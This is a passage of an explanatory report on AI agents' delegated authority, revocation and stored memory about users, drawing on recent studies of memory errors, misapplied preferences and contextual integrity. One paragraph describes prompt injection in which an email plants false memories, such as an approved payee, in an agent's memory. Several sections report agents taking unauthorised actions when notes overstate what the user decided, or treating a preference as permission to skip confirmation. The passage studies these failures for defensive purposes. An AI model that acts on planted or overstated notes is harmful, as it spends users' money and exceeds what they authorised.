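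### Letting the other side check the agent's authority

All of these checks protect the user, but the restaurant or the buyer usually cannot tell whether an agent is entitled to make a deal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent carry three linked digital documents for the other party to check: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and a *delegation token* in which the user authorises that agent to act for her. She signs the token digitally, so nobody can alter it unnoticed, and it can include limits, an expiry date and an address for checking whether she has withdrawn it.

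In the dinner example, the restaurant's booking system could confirm that the agent represents this user and that, until Thursday, it may commit her to a deposit of up to $40. The system could then refuse a $200 deposit even if the agent agreed to it. Signed payment mandates work similarly for purchases.

This differs from how many agents work now. In the OpenID Foundation report, South describes agents that in effect impersonate their users, so that a service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. With delegation, the service's records name both. (Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets an agent's maker identify it to websites, but that alone doesn't establish what a particular user has authorised.)

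With a delegation token, the buyer in the keyboard sale could have seen that software was answering and that Matt Robb had to confirm any price or visit. The buyer would then have had little reason to rely on the agent's "yes", and apparent authority depends on that reliance. But Robb would have had to set these limits and Marketplace to display them.

South and colleagues suggest that users describe their limits in plain language, that a model convert these into structured rules, and that the users review the result. They distinguish limits on *resources*, such as which folders an agent may open, from limits on *tasks*, such as which deals it may accept. They would treat many task limits as guidance and rely mainly on resource limits, because code can enforce these exactly. This is sensible for files, but Robb's trouble came from what the agent agreed to in a channel it was allowed to use.

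They also acknowledge that users may miss a subtle mistake in the converted rules, and that the rules go out of date as new accounts and tools appear. Some limits would bind only if the counterparty enforced them, and a shop has little incentive to turn down a sale. The user also loses some privacy, because the company that vouches for her identity, such as Google, could track where her agents go.

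### What revoking access can reach

A user who no longer trusts an agent can disconnect it from her mailbox, which normally revokes its token. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, revocation can block future reading, but information the agent has already stored needs separate controls, and a message that someone has received can't be recalled. Revocation alone also doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, because the service carrying out the request has to cooperate.

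Cancelling a token may not stop all the work that began with it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that the token may already have been used to create another token or start a scheduled job, and that a service may complete an operation without checking the token again. So if a user disconnects her calendar on Monday, a job set up on Sunday could still book something on Tuesday.

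The problem grows when agents pass work to other agents. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". Some kinds of token let an agent make a more limited copy for a helper without contacting the service that issued the original, so there may be no immediate way to tell every holder that the user has changed her mind. One precaution is to make each token valid for only a small number of uses. A helper whose token allows one booking can't make a second booking, even if news of the revocation never reaches it.

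*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should cancel tokens, stop any pending automated work and, where the law provides for it, require the company to delete the data or limit how long it keeps them. This is probably closer to what most people expect from a "Disconnect" button than cancelling tokens alone.

Even then, the user may not know what has already happened. Suppose the agent submits the $40 deposit, the connection times out, and she revokes its access before it can try again. Revoking access prevents a second payment but doesn't show whether the first one went through. She has to check with the restaurant or her bank to find out.

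## What an agent keeps about its user

An agent can keep its notes, such as the note that Ana is vegetarian, after it loses access to the user's mailbox. These notes are *stored memory*, information about the user that the software carries from one conversation or task to the next.

Users ask for very little of what an agent remembers about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of them. Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory", and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked.

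The true share of requested memories may be a little higher, because a search for fixed phrases misses typos and unusual wording. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs, accepts approximate matches in four languages. It had to set carefully how closely a phrase must match, because looser matching counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands.

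### From a message to a memory

Suppose a user writes, "I got jasmine tea for my sister's birthday. Can you find a card to go with it?" The software first has to identify something worth keeping. By Dash and colleagues' counts, about one message in eleven led to a memory in conversations that produced any.

A model then *extracts* a short claim from the message. An accurate claim would be "Bought jasmine tea for sister's birthday", but the model might write "Likes jasmine tea", mistaking a gift for the buyer's own taste. The software *stores* the claim and may *merge* it with older entries. If a note about green tea already exists, the merged entry might be "Enjoys many kinds of tea", which omits the fact that the jasmine tea was a gift.

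Months later the user asks for a weekend treat. The software *retrieves* entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's document, which now makes the tea look like a good idea. Even a correct memory may not belong in a particular task. An entry may eventually *expire* with age, or the user may *delete* it.

Some memories form when no conversation is under way. OpenAI calls its background process for building them "dreaming" and lets users review the results on a summary page. The user can find the memory about tea there, if she thinks to look before the agent places the order.

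### Four kinds of memory and their mistakes

*MMAG* (Zeppieri, 2025) sorts an agent's memory into five kinds by analogy with human psychology: the current conversation, the user's lasting traits, events and routines, surroundings such as weather, and a temporary workspace for the task. To judge whether a memory is right, it helps more to ask how the agent got it than which kind it is.

A *stated fact*, such as a home address, is usually correct when the user gives it, but it can go out of date. If she moves and forgets to tell the agent, her next parcel goes to the old flat. A stated fact can also be wrong from the start if the agent takes a joke literally, for example by recording an allergy when a user says he is "allergic to mornings". Agents can also mistake fiction for fact. In one conversation that Dash and colleagues quote, a user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting job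 than travel writer, presumably for a story. ChatGPT stored a memory that this person's occupation had changed to creative director of a sustainable fashion brand.

An *inference from behaviour* can be wrong even if the behaviour is recorded perfectly. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That was a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else. Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% came from uploaded files that the rating model couldn't see, so the real share is probably lower.

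Their better-known figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is based on word overlap between a memory and the history. This is a weak test of accuracy. The memory "Likes jasmine tea" is wrong, even though two of its three words come from the message about the sister's birthday.

A *record of a past event* might be "Booked a table for two at an Italian restaurant on October 3". It stays true, but the agent can read too much into it, for example by assuming after one booking that the restaurant is the user's favourite. It can also be incomplete. If the user later cancelled by phone, the agent has a record of the booking but not of the cancellation.

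An agent infers a *learned routine* from a user's repeated behaviour. Zeppieri's example is a user who regularly talks about cooking at weekends. An agent might also learn that somebody orders groceries every Sunday. Routines can end without anyone telling the agent, such as when a child leaves home or the user goes on holiday. An outdated routine matters most when the agent starts work unprompted, because the agent may fill a grocery basket for more people than now live in the household.

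Entries can also conflict. Suppose a note from March records that the user is vegetarian, and another from June records that she ordered steak. Zeppieri lists several ways to choose between such entries, including preferring the newest one or preferring lasting traits. An agent that preferred the newest entry would conclude that she eats meat, even if she ordered the steak for a guest. Preferring lasting traits would avoid that mistake, but the same rule applied to addresses would make the agent keep sending parcels to her old flat. Neither rule works without some indication of what each entry is based on.

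### Storing what happened or what it implies

An agent can avoid bad summaries by keeping the user's actual messages and orders, but the model then has to interpret them each time, often by reading a very long document. The agent can instead store conclusions, which are short and ready to use. If a conclusion is wrong, though, the evidence against it may be gone.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that keeps the raw history and also draws conclusions from it. A small language model, the *writer*, is trained to draw these conclusions for the task at hand, and the agent reads the writer's notes instead of the history.

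The main example for HabitusMem, a memory system, is an order for wine. A user has repeatedly rejected wines from Penfolds, an Australian producer, and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Other memory systems pass the agent fragments such as past purchases and a bad review, and the agent orders the wrong wine or none. HabitusMem infers that the user likes mid-priced, layered reds and rejects Penfolds, and records this in its notes. The agent then places the same order as it would with a correct profile of the user.

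Each note has four parts: a *claim*, the *evidence* for it, its *scope* (where it applies) and its *status* (active, replaced by a later preference, or withdrawn). In one example, a user asks for dog food without giving a brand, flavour, size or address. The notes include the brand ZIWI, with references to three past messages. They list chicken as the flavour the dog is eating now and beef as an alternative already in the user's basket.

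Lu and colleagues call these notes beliefs about the user, and they borrow a rule from probability theory to describe how such a belief should change:

new belief ∝ (chance of this observation if the belief is true) × (old belief, adjusted for the chance that the user has changed)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. To apply the rule to the tea with invented numbers, suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that the user enjoys jasmine tea. In a given month, someone who enjoys it buys some for himself with probability 0.4, and someone who doesn't does so with probability 0.1. If the user buys some for himself, the two products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the belief rises to 80%. He is about equally likely to buy it as a present for his sister whether or not he enjoys it himself, so that purchase should leave the belief at about 50%.

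The adjustment for change lowers the agent's confidence in an address as it ages. If the agent was 95% sure of an address and one user in ten moves each year, it should be about 86% sure after a year and 77% sure after two, even if nobody has mentioned a move.

Lu and colleagues use the rule as a guide to what the notes should contain, but HabitusMem doesn't calculate any of these probabilities. Its writer learns from examples to produce labels such as "always" or "retracted". Those labels change when the history contains a reason to change them, so if a user moves and never mentions it, her old address can stay "active" indefinitely.

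### How well HabitusMem works

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what would suit a particular user, and on 771 simulated errands, such as deliveries and travel bookings. The agent attempted each errand four times, while another language model played the user and graded the result. The table gives the results with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the agent. A-MEM scored highest of the five competing memory systems on both measures shown.

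| What the agent received | Questions answered correctly | Errands completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| A-MEM's notes | 48.9% | 10.0% |
| HabitusMem's notes | 53.7% | 13.1% |
| The full history | 56.9% | 13.0% |
| A correct profile of the user | Not tested | 11.9% |

HabitusMem beat the other memory systems, but its lead over the full history on errands was only one errand out of 771. With a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lead was larger, at 12.8% to 11.0%. HabitusMem's clearer advantage is that its notes are shorter, typically about a sixtieth as long as the full history on the question test.

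The last row shows that a correct profile isn't enough to make the agent reliable. Even with one, it completed fewer than one errand in eight every time, so it must usually have failed for some other reason. A stronger agent would presumably do better.

The evidence for labelling each note is mixed. Lu and colleagues trained a second writer to produce plain sentences without labels for evidence, scope and status. The labelled version scored 1.3 points higher on the questions with Qwen and 1.9 points higher with DeepSeek. The plain version had more errands that were completed in all four attempts (17.3% with Qwen and 13.6% with DeepSeek), but fewer that were completed at least once. With DeepSeek, the differences on errands were too small to rule out chance.

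Some smaller tests each used ten invented histories to examine a particular mistake. In all ten gift cases, such as jasmine tea bought for a sister, the writer recorded that the item was a present. It also marked all ten withdrawn preferences as withdrawn, while the plain version marked none. But the agents often ignored the label. When the right answer depended on not using a withdrawn preference, Qwen got one case in ten right and DeepSeek got two. When a newer preference had replaced the old one, each got nine right.

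A model may therefore read a "retracted" label and still use the note, just as it may read an instruction to ask before spending and then spend without asking. Program code that removed retracted notes before the model saw them would be more dependable.

### What a useful record contains

HabitusMem's notes lack some things a person would want when checking them. The table shows a fuller record for the tea.

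| Field | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sister likes jasmine tea | |
| Source | The user's message about a birthday present | Taking the gift for the user's own taste |
| Date | March 14, 2026 | Treating an old fact as current |
| Confidence | Implied once | Giving a passing remark the weight of a firm rule |
| Scope | Presents for the sister | Ordering it for the user's own kitchen |
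| Expiry | Check again after a year | Relying on it indefinitely |

Confidence is the easiest field to fill in badly, because a model can attach "92%" to almost anything. In Yan's tool-labelling test, the model's reported confidence rarely flagged a doubtful case. A note about where the information came from, such as "You told me this" or "guessed from two orders", gives the user something she can check.

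How long an agent keeps a fact should depend on the kind of fact. A note that the user is preparing for a job interview, much like one memory Dash and colleagues quote, is useless after the interview. A nut allergy should probably never expire by itself. An address falls in between, and the agent could confirm it before sending anything expensive. OpenAI has made progress on keeping memories current. The Decoder reports that the company's freshness score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, which still leaves plenty of room for outdated memories.

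The user also needs to be able to read and correct the record, which is difficult with a system like HabitusMem. It writes new notes whenever the request or the history changes, so editing the current notes would not make a lasting correction. The user has to add the correction to the history as another message. On the errands, the model that writes the notes read only the beginning and the most recent part of a long history, so it could eventually miss a correction as newer messages accumulated.

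However, the notes are useful because they are written afresh for each question. When Lu and colleagues hid the current question from the note writer, Qwen's accuracy fell to 40.0%, lower than with no memory. A product could keep a permanent record that the user can edit and select from it for each task, but the user would then be checking a different text from the one the agent reads.

### What remains after the user deletes something

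ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It has a page that summarises what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may leave things out. ChatGPT may also list sources under a personalised answer, though not necessarily all of them. To remove a fact completely, the user has to find every place that holds it.

Dots can also hold information about their users. According to Sataua, users can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. OpenAI accepts requests to see, correct or delete personal information.

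Odin AI, which sells agent software to businesses, asks for approval before it uses a new memory. Odin AI's *Memory Settings* describes a list of pending memories that someone can approve or reject, each with the message that triggered it and a confidence score. This would catch many bad inferences, but it also adds more prompts that people may approve without reading.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
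|---|---|---|
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | ChatGPT stops using that memory | The chat it came from, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat in ChatGPT | The chat leaves the history | Any separate memory saved from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT | OpenAI schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
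| Disconnects Gmail from ChatGPT | ChatGPT can't read the mailbox again | Conversations that already used the emails |
| Turns off sharing between dots and ChatGPT | The two stop sharing memory | Information the agent already received |
| Turns off memory in Odin AI | The agent saves nothing new | Approved memories, which the agent still uses |

These controls mix two meanings of "forget", to stop using a fact and to erase it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to forget a preference for modernist architecture. HabitusMem keeps a note of the preference and marks it as withdrawn. Lu and colleagues argue that the agent needs the note to recognise the topic and avoid it.

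That was true in their test, where three of the four possible answers mentioned the preference, but in ordinary use an agent that had lost the preference would have no reason to bring it up. The better argument for keeping a note of what to forget is that the old chats usually survive, and the software can learn the same thing from them again. OpenAI says this may happen when someone turns Memory off and later turns it back on. But a user who wants a diagnosis or a former partner's name deleted won't want it kept in a list of things to forget.

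OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in ChatGPT's saved memories for 35% of participants. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model classified the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Since so few memories of any kind followed a user's request, ChatGPT probably stored much of this health information unasked.

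ChatGPT users can start a temporary chat, which creates no memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword questions before they reach ChatGPT. For example, the models turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. Rewording suits a chatbot better than an agent, which needs to know who the user is to book a clinic appointment.

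Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents a memory layer meant to protect a user's data across devices. Securing data does not make it accurate, so an agent could still keep a wrong address.

### People who never agreed to be remembered

Ana told a friend, not OpenAI or Meta, that she was vegetarian, and she may not know that her friend uses an agent. Sataua points out that agents work better the more they know about a user, and perhaps about the user's friends, family and colleagues too. Lu and colleagues' examples include a partner's diet and the sister's taste in tea. A host needs this sort of information to plan a dinner party, and a human assistant would write it down too.

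But only the account holder can use the controls above. Ana can't open the summary page to check what it contains about her, and if the note is wrong, she may not find out until the food arrives. The GDPR exempts individuals processing data for purely personal purposes, but it still applies to companies that provide the means to do so. Ana could in principle ask the company for her data, but she would first have to know about the note, and the company would have to work out which "Ana" in somebody else's account she was.

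An agent could at least keep less information. The temporary workspace in Zeppieri's scheme empties when a task ends, which would be enough for noting the diet of a guest who comes once. A lasting note is more useful for a close friend, but the agent can record only "vegetarian" and not the conversation in which she explained why.

Other people can also plant false memories through prompt injection. An email might tell the agent to remember that its user prefers a certain shop or has approved a certain payee. If the software stores this, the false memory can affect purchases weeks later, even after the user has deleted the email. The source field helps because it shows when a claim about the user rests only on a stranger's email and so deserves suspicion.

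OpenAI says that some connected content and app calls can block ChatGPT from saving new memories. A stricter product could accept memories only from the user's own messages, but its agent then couldn't save the user's new address from a removal company's invoice.

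## When a stored preference should be used

An agent whose notes are all correct can still book a steakhouse for Ana despite having a note that she is vegetarian. It can also use a note where it doesn't belong, for example by adding the user's favourite emojis to a letter to the tax office. This second mistake is called *misapplication*. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because an agent that uses its notes more readily may also misapply more of them.

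### Remembering a fact without acting on it

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. The chatbot stores the allergy. In a later conversation, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the chatbot suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. That answer alone doesn't show whether the chatbot had lost the fact or still had it and failed to use it.

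To separate these explanations, they tested each fact twice. For a pollen allergy, the "Know" test was the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test was a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, with no mention of allergies. The tests ran in separate sessions so that one couldn't give away the answer to the other. To pass the Act test, a system had to take better account of the allergy than the same model did without memory, as judged by another language model.

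The study covered 16 systems and 1,000 facts about 50 invented people. Its main measure is the *utilisation rate*:

utilisation rate = facts that passed both tests ÷ facts that passed the Know test

If a system recalls 80 facts and acts on 40 of them, its rate is 50%. The best system, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet reading the full history, acted on about two thirds of the facts it recalled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on 57%. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% when reading the full history, but 54.6% when using Mem0, a memory system that stores short facts. These rates are averages over three ways of revealing a fact: stating it, mentioning it in passing, and behaving in a way that implies it.

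The systems acted least often on facts about health and second least often on facts about emotional difficulties, even though they recalled the emotional difficulties best. Feng, Ma and Chersoni suggest that such facts take more reasoning to apply. A model can act on a taste for Thai food by suggesting a Thai restaurant, but it has to work out that a pollen allergy matters for a picnic in a meadow.

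In 722 cases, Mem0 had recalled a fact but the answer ignored it. Adding the original conversation to the model's document fixed 31% of them, so in those cases the software had failed to look up the right passage. In another 53%, the model succeeded only when it received the fact in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". In the remaining 16%, it didn't act on the fact even when it was stated plainly.

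An agent could therefore keep a short, plainly worded list of allergies and similar facts, and include it in every task involving food or travel. Based on these figures, that might prevent about five in six failures. A user with a dangerous allergy would still have to check the order.

The test is somewhat harsh, because an answer fails if the version without memory suits the user just as well. Most of the systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was far from the best model even when the study came out. But the systems had few similar facts to confuse with the right one, and a real mailbox would contain more.

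### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite failure with formal letters and messages. They gave ten invented users five preferences each about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, bold text or a nickname. Models then wrote on these users' behalf to 39 kinds of recipient, including a tax official and a bank's loan officer. Three people had decided beforehand which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

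The *misapplication rate* is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model used anyway. The *appropriate application rate* is the share of suitable preferences that it used. An invented letter to the tax office shows how they work:

| Stored preference | Suits the letter? | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold headings | Yes | Yes |
| Short paragraphs | Yes | No |
| Jokes | No | Yes |
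| Emojis | No | Yes |
| Signing as "Rambo" | No | No |

The model used two of the three unsuitable preferences, so its misapplication rate is 67%. It used one of the two suitable ones, so its appropriate application rate is 50%. Both rates are needed because a model that used all five preferences would score 100% on each, and one that used none would score 0%.

Yoon and colleagues ran ten models with an ordinary memory prompt. They then gave some of them an extra instruction to include preferences that suited the task and leave out the rest. The table shows the four leading models.

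| Model | Misapplied: ordinary prompt | Misapplied: extra instruction | Correctly applied: ordinary prompt | Correctly applied: extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, one loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The models had particular trouble leaving out emojis and nicknames. Every model could list all the stored preferences when asked, so forgetting didn't cause these errors.

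Yoon and colleagues conclude that models follow all preferences more or less strongly as a group instead of choosing among them. That fits the results for a small model from Mistral, which misapplied only 38.5% of unsuitable preferences but used only 49.8% of the suitable ones. It fits the four leading models less well, because they all used almost the same share of suitable preferences while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. The extra instruction also removed most of Gemini's mistakes and reduced its correct use by less than four percentage points, so much of the problem seems to come from how the software presents the notes.

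The remaining mistakes are too common for letters that no one checks before they are sent. The average message had 3.3 stored preferences that didn't suit it, so even with the instruction, Gemini would make about four such mistakes in every ten messages and GPT-5.2 about seven. Newer models may do better.

### Ignore, support or dominate

Everyday requests are harder than a letter to a tax official, which has well-known conventions, because the agent has to work out what the user has in mind. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. The stored preference and the request are both about music, so the software retrieves the preference and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

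The RPEval benchmark sorts each pairing of a preference and a request into one of three types. The table gives examples of each type and the share of cases that people and four language models sorted correctly.

| Type | Example | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore: the preference doesn't help | Likes blue; wants a reading list | 86% | 6–38% |
| Support: it helps, but other answers are fine | Likes spicy food; wants a restaurant | 100% | 34–84% |
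| Dominate: the answer must respect it | Vegetarian; wants a restaurant | 98% | 24–96% |

When a request came with several preferences, people sorted all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time. In written answers, the models rarely ignored a relevant preference. Far more often, they narrowed the answer to fit a preference when general suggestions would have been just as good, or added unnecessary personalised suggestions.

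This is compatible with *Know It, Act on It*, in which models often neglected what they remembered, because the two studies present preferences differently. RPEval gives the model the preference directly, while the other study placed it in a long history and often required some reasoning to connect it with the request. A model can therefore overuse the preferences it is shown and still miss a relevant one in a long history.

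Feng, Gan and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, though their evidence is mixed. GPT-5 ignored only 12% of these preferences, compared with 28% for the older GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst, at 6%.

The models in RPEval did badly even though their prompts told them to judge whether each preference applied. A similar instruction had worked well in BenchPreS, probably because formal letters leave less doubt about what is suitable. For everyday requests, Feng, Gan and colleagues propose having the model imagine how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference used. They score each possible intention roughly as follows:

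probability of the intention ∝ (chance of this wording, given the intention) × (chance of the intention, given the notes)

Someone who wanted pounding drums at bedtime would probably have said so, so a plain request for sleep music is evidence that they don't want them. This method treated every preference correctly in 73% of cases that had given a commercial assistant trouble, compared with 48% for simply adding the notes to the prompt.

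The three types are also useful for planning the dinner. Ana's vegetarian diet should matter most in choosing the restaurant. The user's dislike of eating before seven should favor a later table, but if Ana is free only at half past six, an early dinner may be better than none. The user's taste in tea should not affect either choice.

### What people preferred for themselves

The labels in these tests came from researchers' judgements about invented users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how 87 people wanted their own stored memories used. Each participant built a profile from their ChatGPT history and recent events in their life, then compared pairs of answers to questions they had actually asked. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to nine of the person's stored memories for only one of them. After quality checks, 821 comparisons remained.

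The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction, memory made no clear difference to how often people liked the answer, and telling the model to personalise more made the answers less popular. People more often preferred the version with memory when GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5 wrote it, but they preferred the version without memory by 59.5% to 30.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote it.

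In one comparison, a participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model had to ask what "them" meant. With a note about a Spider-Man trilogy, it recommended one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred this answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The personalised answer scheduled the main work for noon because a note listed that as their most productive time. This participant much preferred the general answer. Neither participant gave a reason for their preference, and the answers also differed in length and layout, which influenced people's choices across the study.

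These results don't show how useful memory is for a typical question, because the researchers chose the 15 pairs per person in which memory had changed the answer most. People also weren't entirely consistent. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. People might be stricter about memory in an agent that acts, because an unwanted booking does more harm than a disappointing paragraph about a presentation.

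Developers often use automatic judges to compare answers, and these judges chose personalised answers more often than people did. Among the comparisons with a strong preference, participants chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a specialised scoring model with access to the memories chose it 81% of the time. A company that tuned its agent to score well with such judges would probably make it use memory more than its users want.

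### Contextual integrity

All these tests measure whether a preference improves the result. When the agent writes to somebody else, it also has to consider whether that person should receive the information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory for questions like this, called *contextual integrity*, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the theory has become the de facto standard framework for reasoning about what language models may disclose.

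In the theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting (such as a clinic, a school or a friendship), not that it stays secret. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is passed on. This condition is called the *transmission principle*, and examples are "with consent", "in confidence" and "as the law requires".

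Suppose an agent has a note that its user has coeliac disease, an illness in which gluten damages the gut. The agent books a restaurant, then writes to the user's manager that the user will be at a medical check-up on Thursday morning.

| Feature | Restaurant booking | Email to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The agent, for the user | The agent, for the user |
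| Recipient | The restaurant | The user's manager |
| Information | Coeliac disease | Coeliac disease |
| Transmission principle | Diners tell the kitchen what it needs to feed them safely | Employees decide whether to tell a manager about an illness |

The agent should tell the restaurant about the disease, because leaving it out could make the user sick. The email to the manager should say only "a medical appointment", unless the user has asked the agent to explain. The disease is equally sensitive in both messages, so a simple rule such as "never share health information" would stop the agent from telling the restaurant. Under "share what is relevant", the agent might tell the manager too, since the disease is arguably relevant to the check-up.

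Suppose the same manager is ordering sandwiches for a team lunch and asks about dietary needs. The agent could properly reply that the user needs gluten-free food. The subject, sender, recipient and information are the same as in the email about the check-up, but the purpose has changed. The theory can cover this through the transmission principle, but Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that "use" should perhaps be a separate feature. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what agents disclose through their tools, gives a similar example in which a postal address is appropriate to disclose for arranging a delivery but not for a product-support request.

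Existing norms aren't always good. Nissenbaum presumes in their favour but would test them against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical values and the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality passes this test partly because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, a user who finds her diagnosis in an email her agent wrote to her workplace may stop telling the agent about her health, and it then couldn't tell a restaurant that she needs to avoid gluten.

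Norms also vary between offices, and some people would happily tell their manager. When the agent is unsure, it should leave the detail out, because the user can add it later but can't take it back.

Models often share stored personal information when they shouldn't. One test, CIMemories, pairs invented personal profiles with tasks such as applying for a loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives medical history as an example of what shouldn't be shared in that task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models broke the norms for sharing up to 69% of personal attributes in the test.

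The company behind the agent could also receive the note about coeliac disease, and might want to use it to advertise gluten-free bread. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that an agent must not use data beyond the task the user requested, for advertising or anything else, unless the user has explicitly expressed a preference for that use.

### A preference can't enlarge the task

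Even when a stored preference is correct, relevant and proper to share, the agent might still lack permission to act on it. This section defends the rule that an agent may use a preference to make a choice the user has already delegated, but not to expand what the user has delegated.

Suppose the agent's notes include "usually flies business class". For a trip to Lisbon on the 12th, an economy seat costs $450 and a business seat $2,900. What the agent may do with the note depends on the request:

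| Request | What the note can do |
|---|---|
| "What flights are there to Lisbon on the 12th?" | Put business fares at the top of the list |
| "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on the 12th." | Nothing, because the request settles the matter |
| "Book me a flight to Lisbon on the 12th, up to $3,000." | Choose the business seat |
| "Book me a flight to Lisbon on the 12th." | Suggest the business seat, but not authorise the fare |

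The last request is the difficult one. The user has asked for a booking but left the class open. If the agent uses the note to choose the class, it is also deciding whether to spend an extra $2,450. The note records what the user chose on earlier trips, but not the circumstances. Perhaps an employer paid, or the user had points to spend. When she booked those flights herself, she saw each price before agreeing to it.

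In the law of agency, authority depends on what the principal has said or done, and her past business-class flights can help the agent interpret a request. But booking those flights herself shows her taste, which is different from letting the agent buy them. If the agent had booked six business-class tickets and she had paid for them without complaint, that would be some evidence that she is content for it to do so. Even then, the agent would do better to ask her once for a standing rule than to infer one from her silence.

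The rule also limits the damage when stored preferences are wrong, as they sometimes are when software treats a gift as evidence of the buyer's own taste. If the agent uses preferences only to choose among options the user has already allowed, a wrong one leads to a worse choice within her limits. Letting preferences extend those limits would mean that a mistaken note about business class costs her $2,450, and that a stranger who plants a false note can spend her money.

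Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *When Memory Becomes Authority* how easily notes gain authority they shouldn't have. For example, a free Thursday evening on a calendar doesn't mean the user intends to book something. The researchers built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim or made a decision, while in the other the same content came only from another source, such as a web tool or the assistant's own suggestion. They then used seven kinds of memory software, each running on seven models, to turn the histories into notes.

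In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes made such a claim look as if the user had stated or decided it. The remaining combination avoided the mistake only because it didn't store any of those claims. In a later test that always supplied a misleading note with the source removed, the same seven models took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time on average. In a test of the whole process, where the software often failed to store or retrieve the claim, the rate was 16.9%. The rate fell to zero when each note had a label recording how much authority its source had, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

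Those labels would stop an airline's suggestion from being mistaken for the user's wish. They wouldn't fully solve the business-class problem, because "I usually fly business" does come from the user. A note also needs to record whether the user was describing a preference or giving an instruction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how this distinction can gradually be lost in ordinary use. Over many conversations, a preference for fast checkout "quietly becomes a license to skip confirmation on a purchase".

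### How far people would let an agent buy

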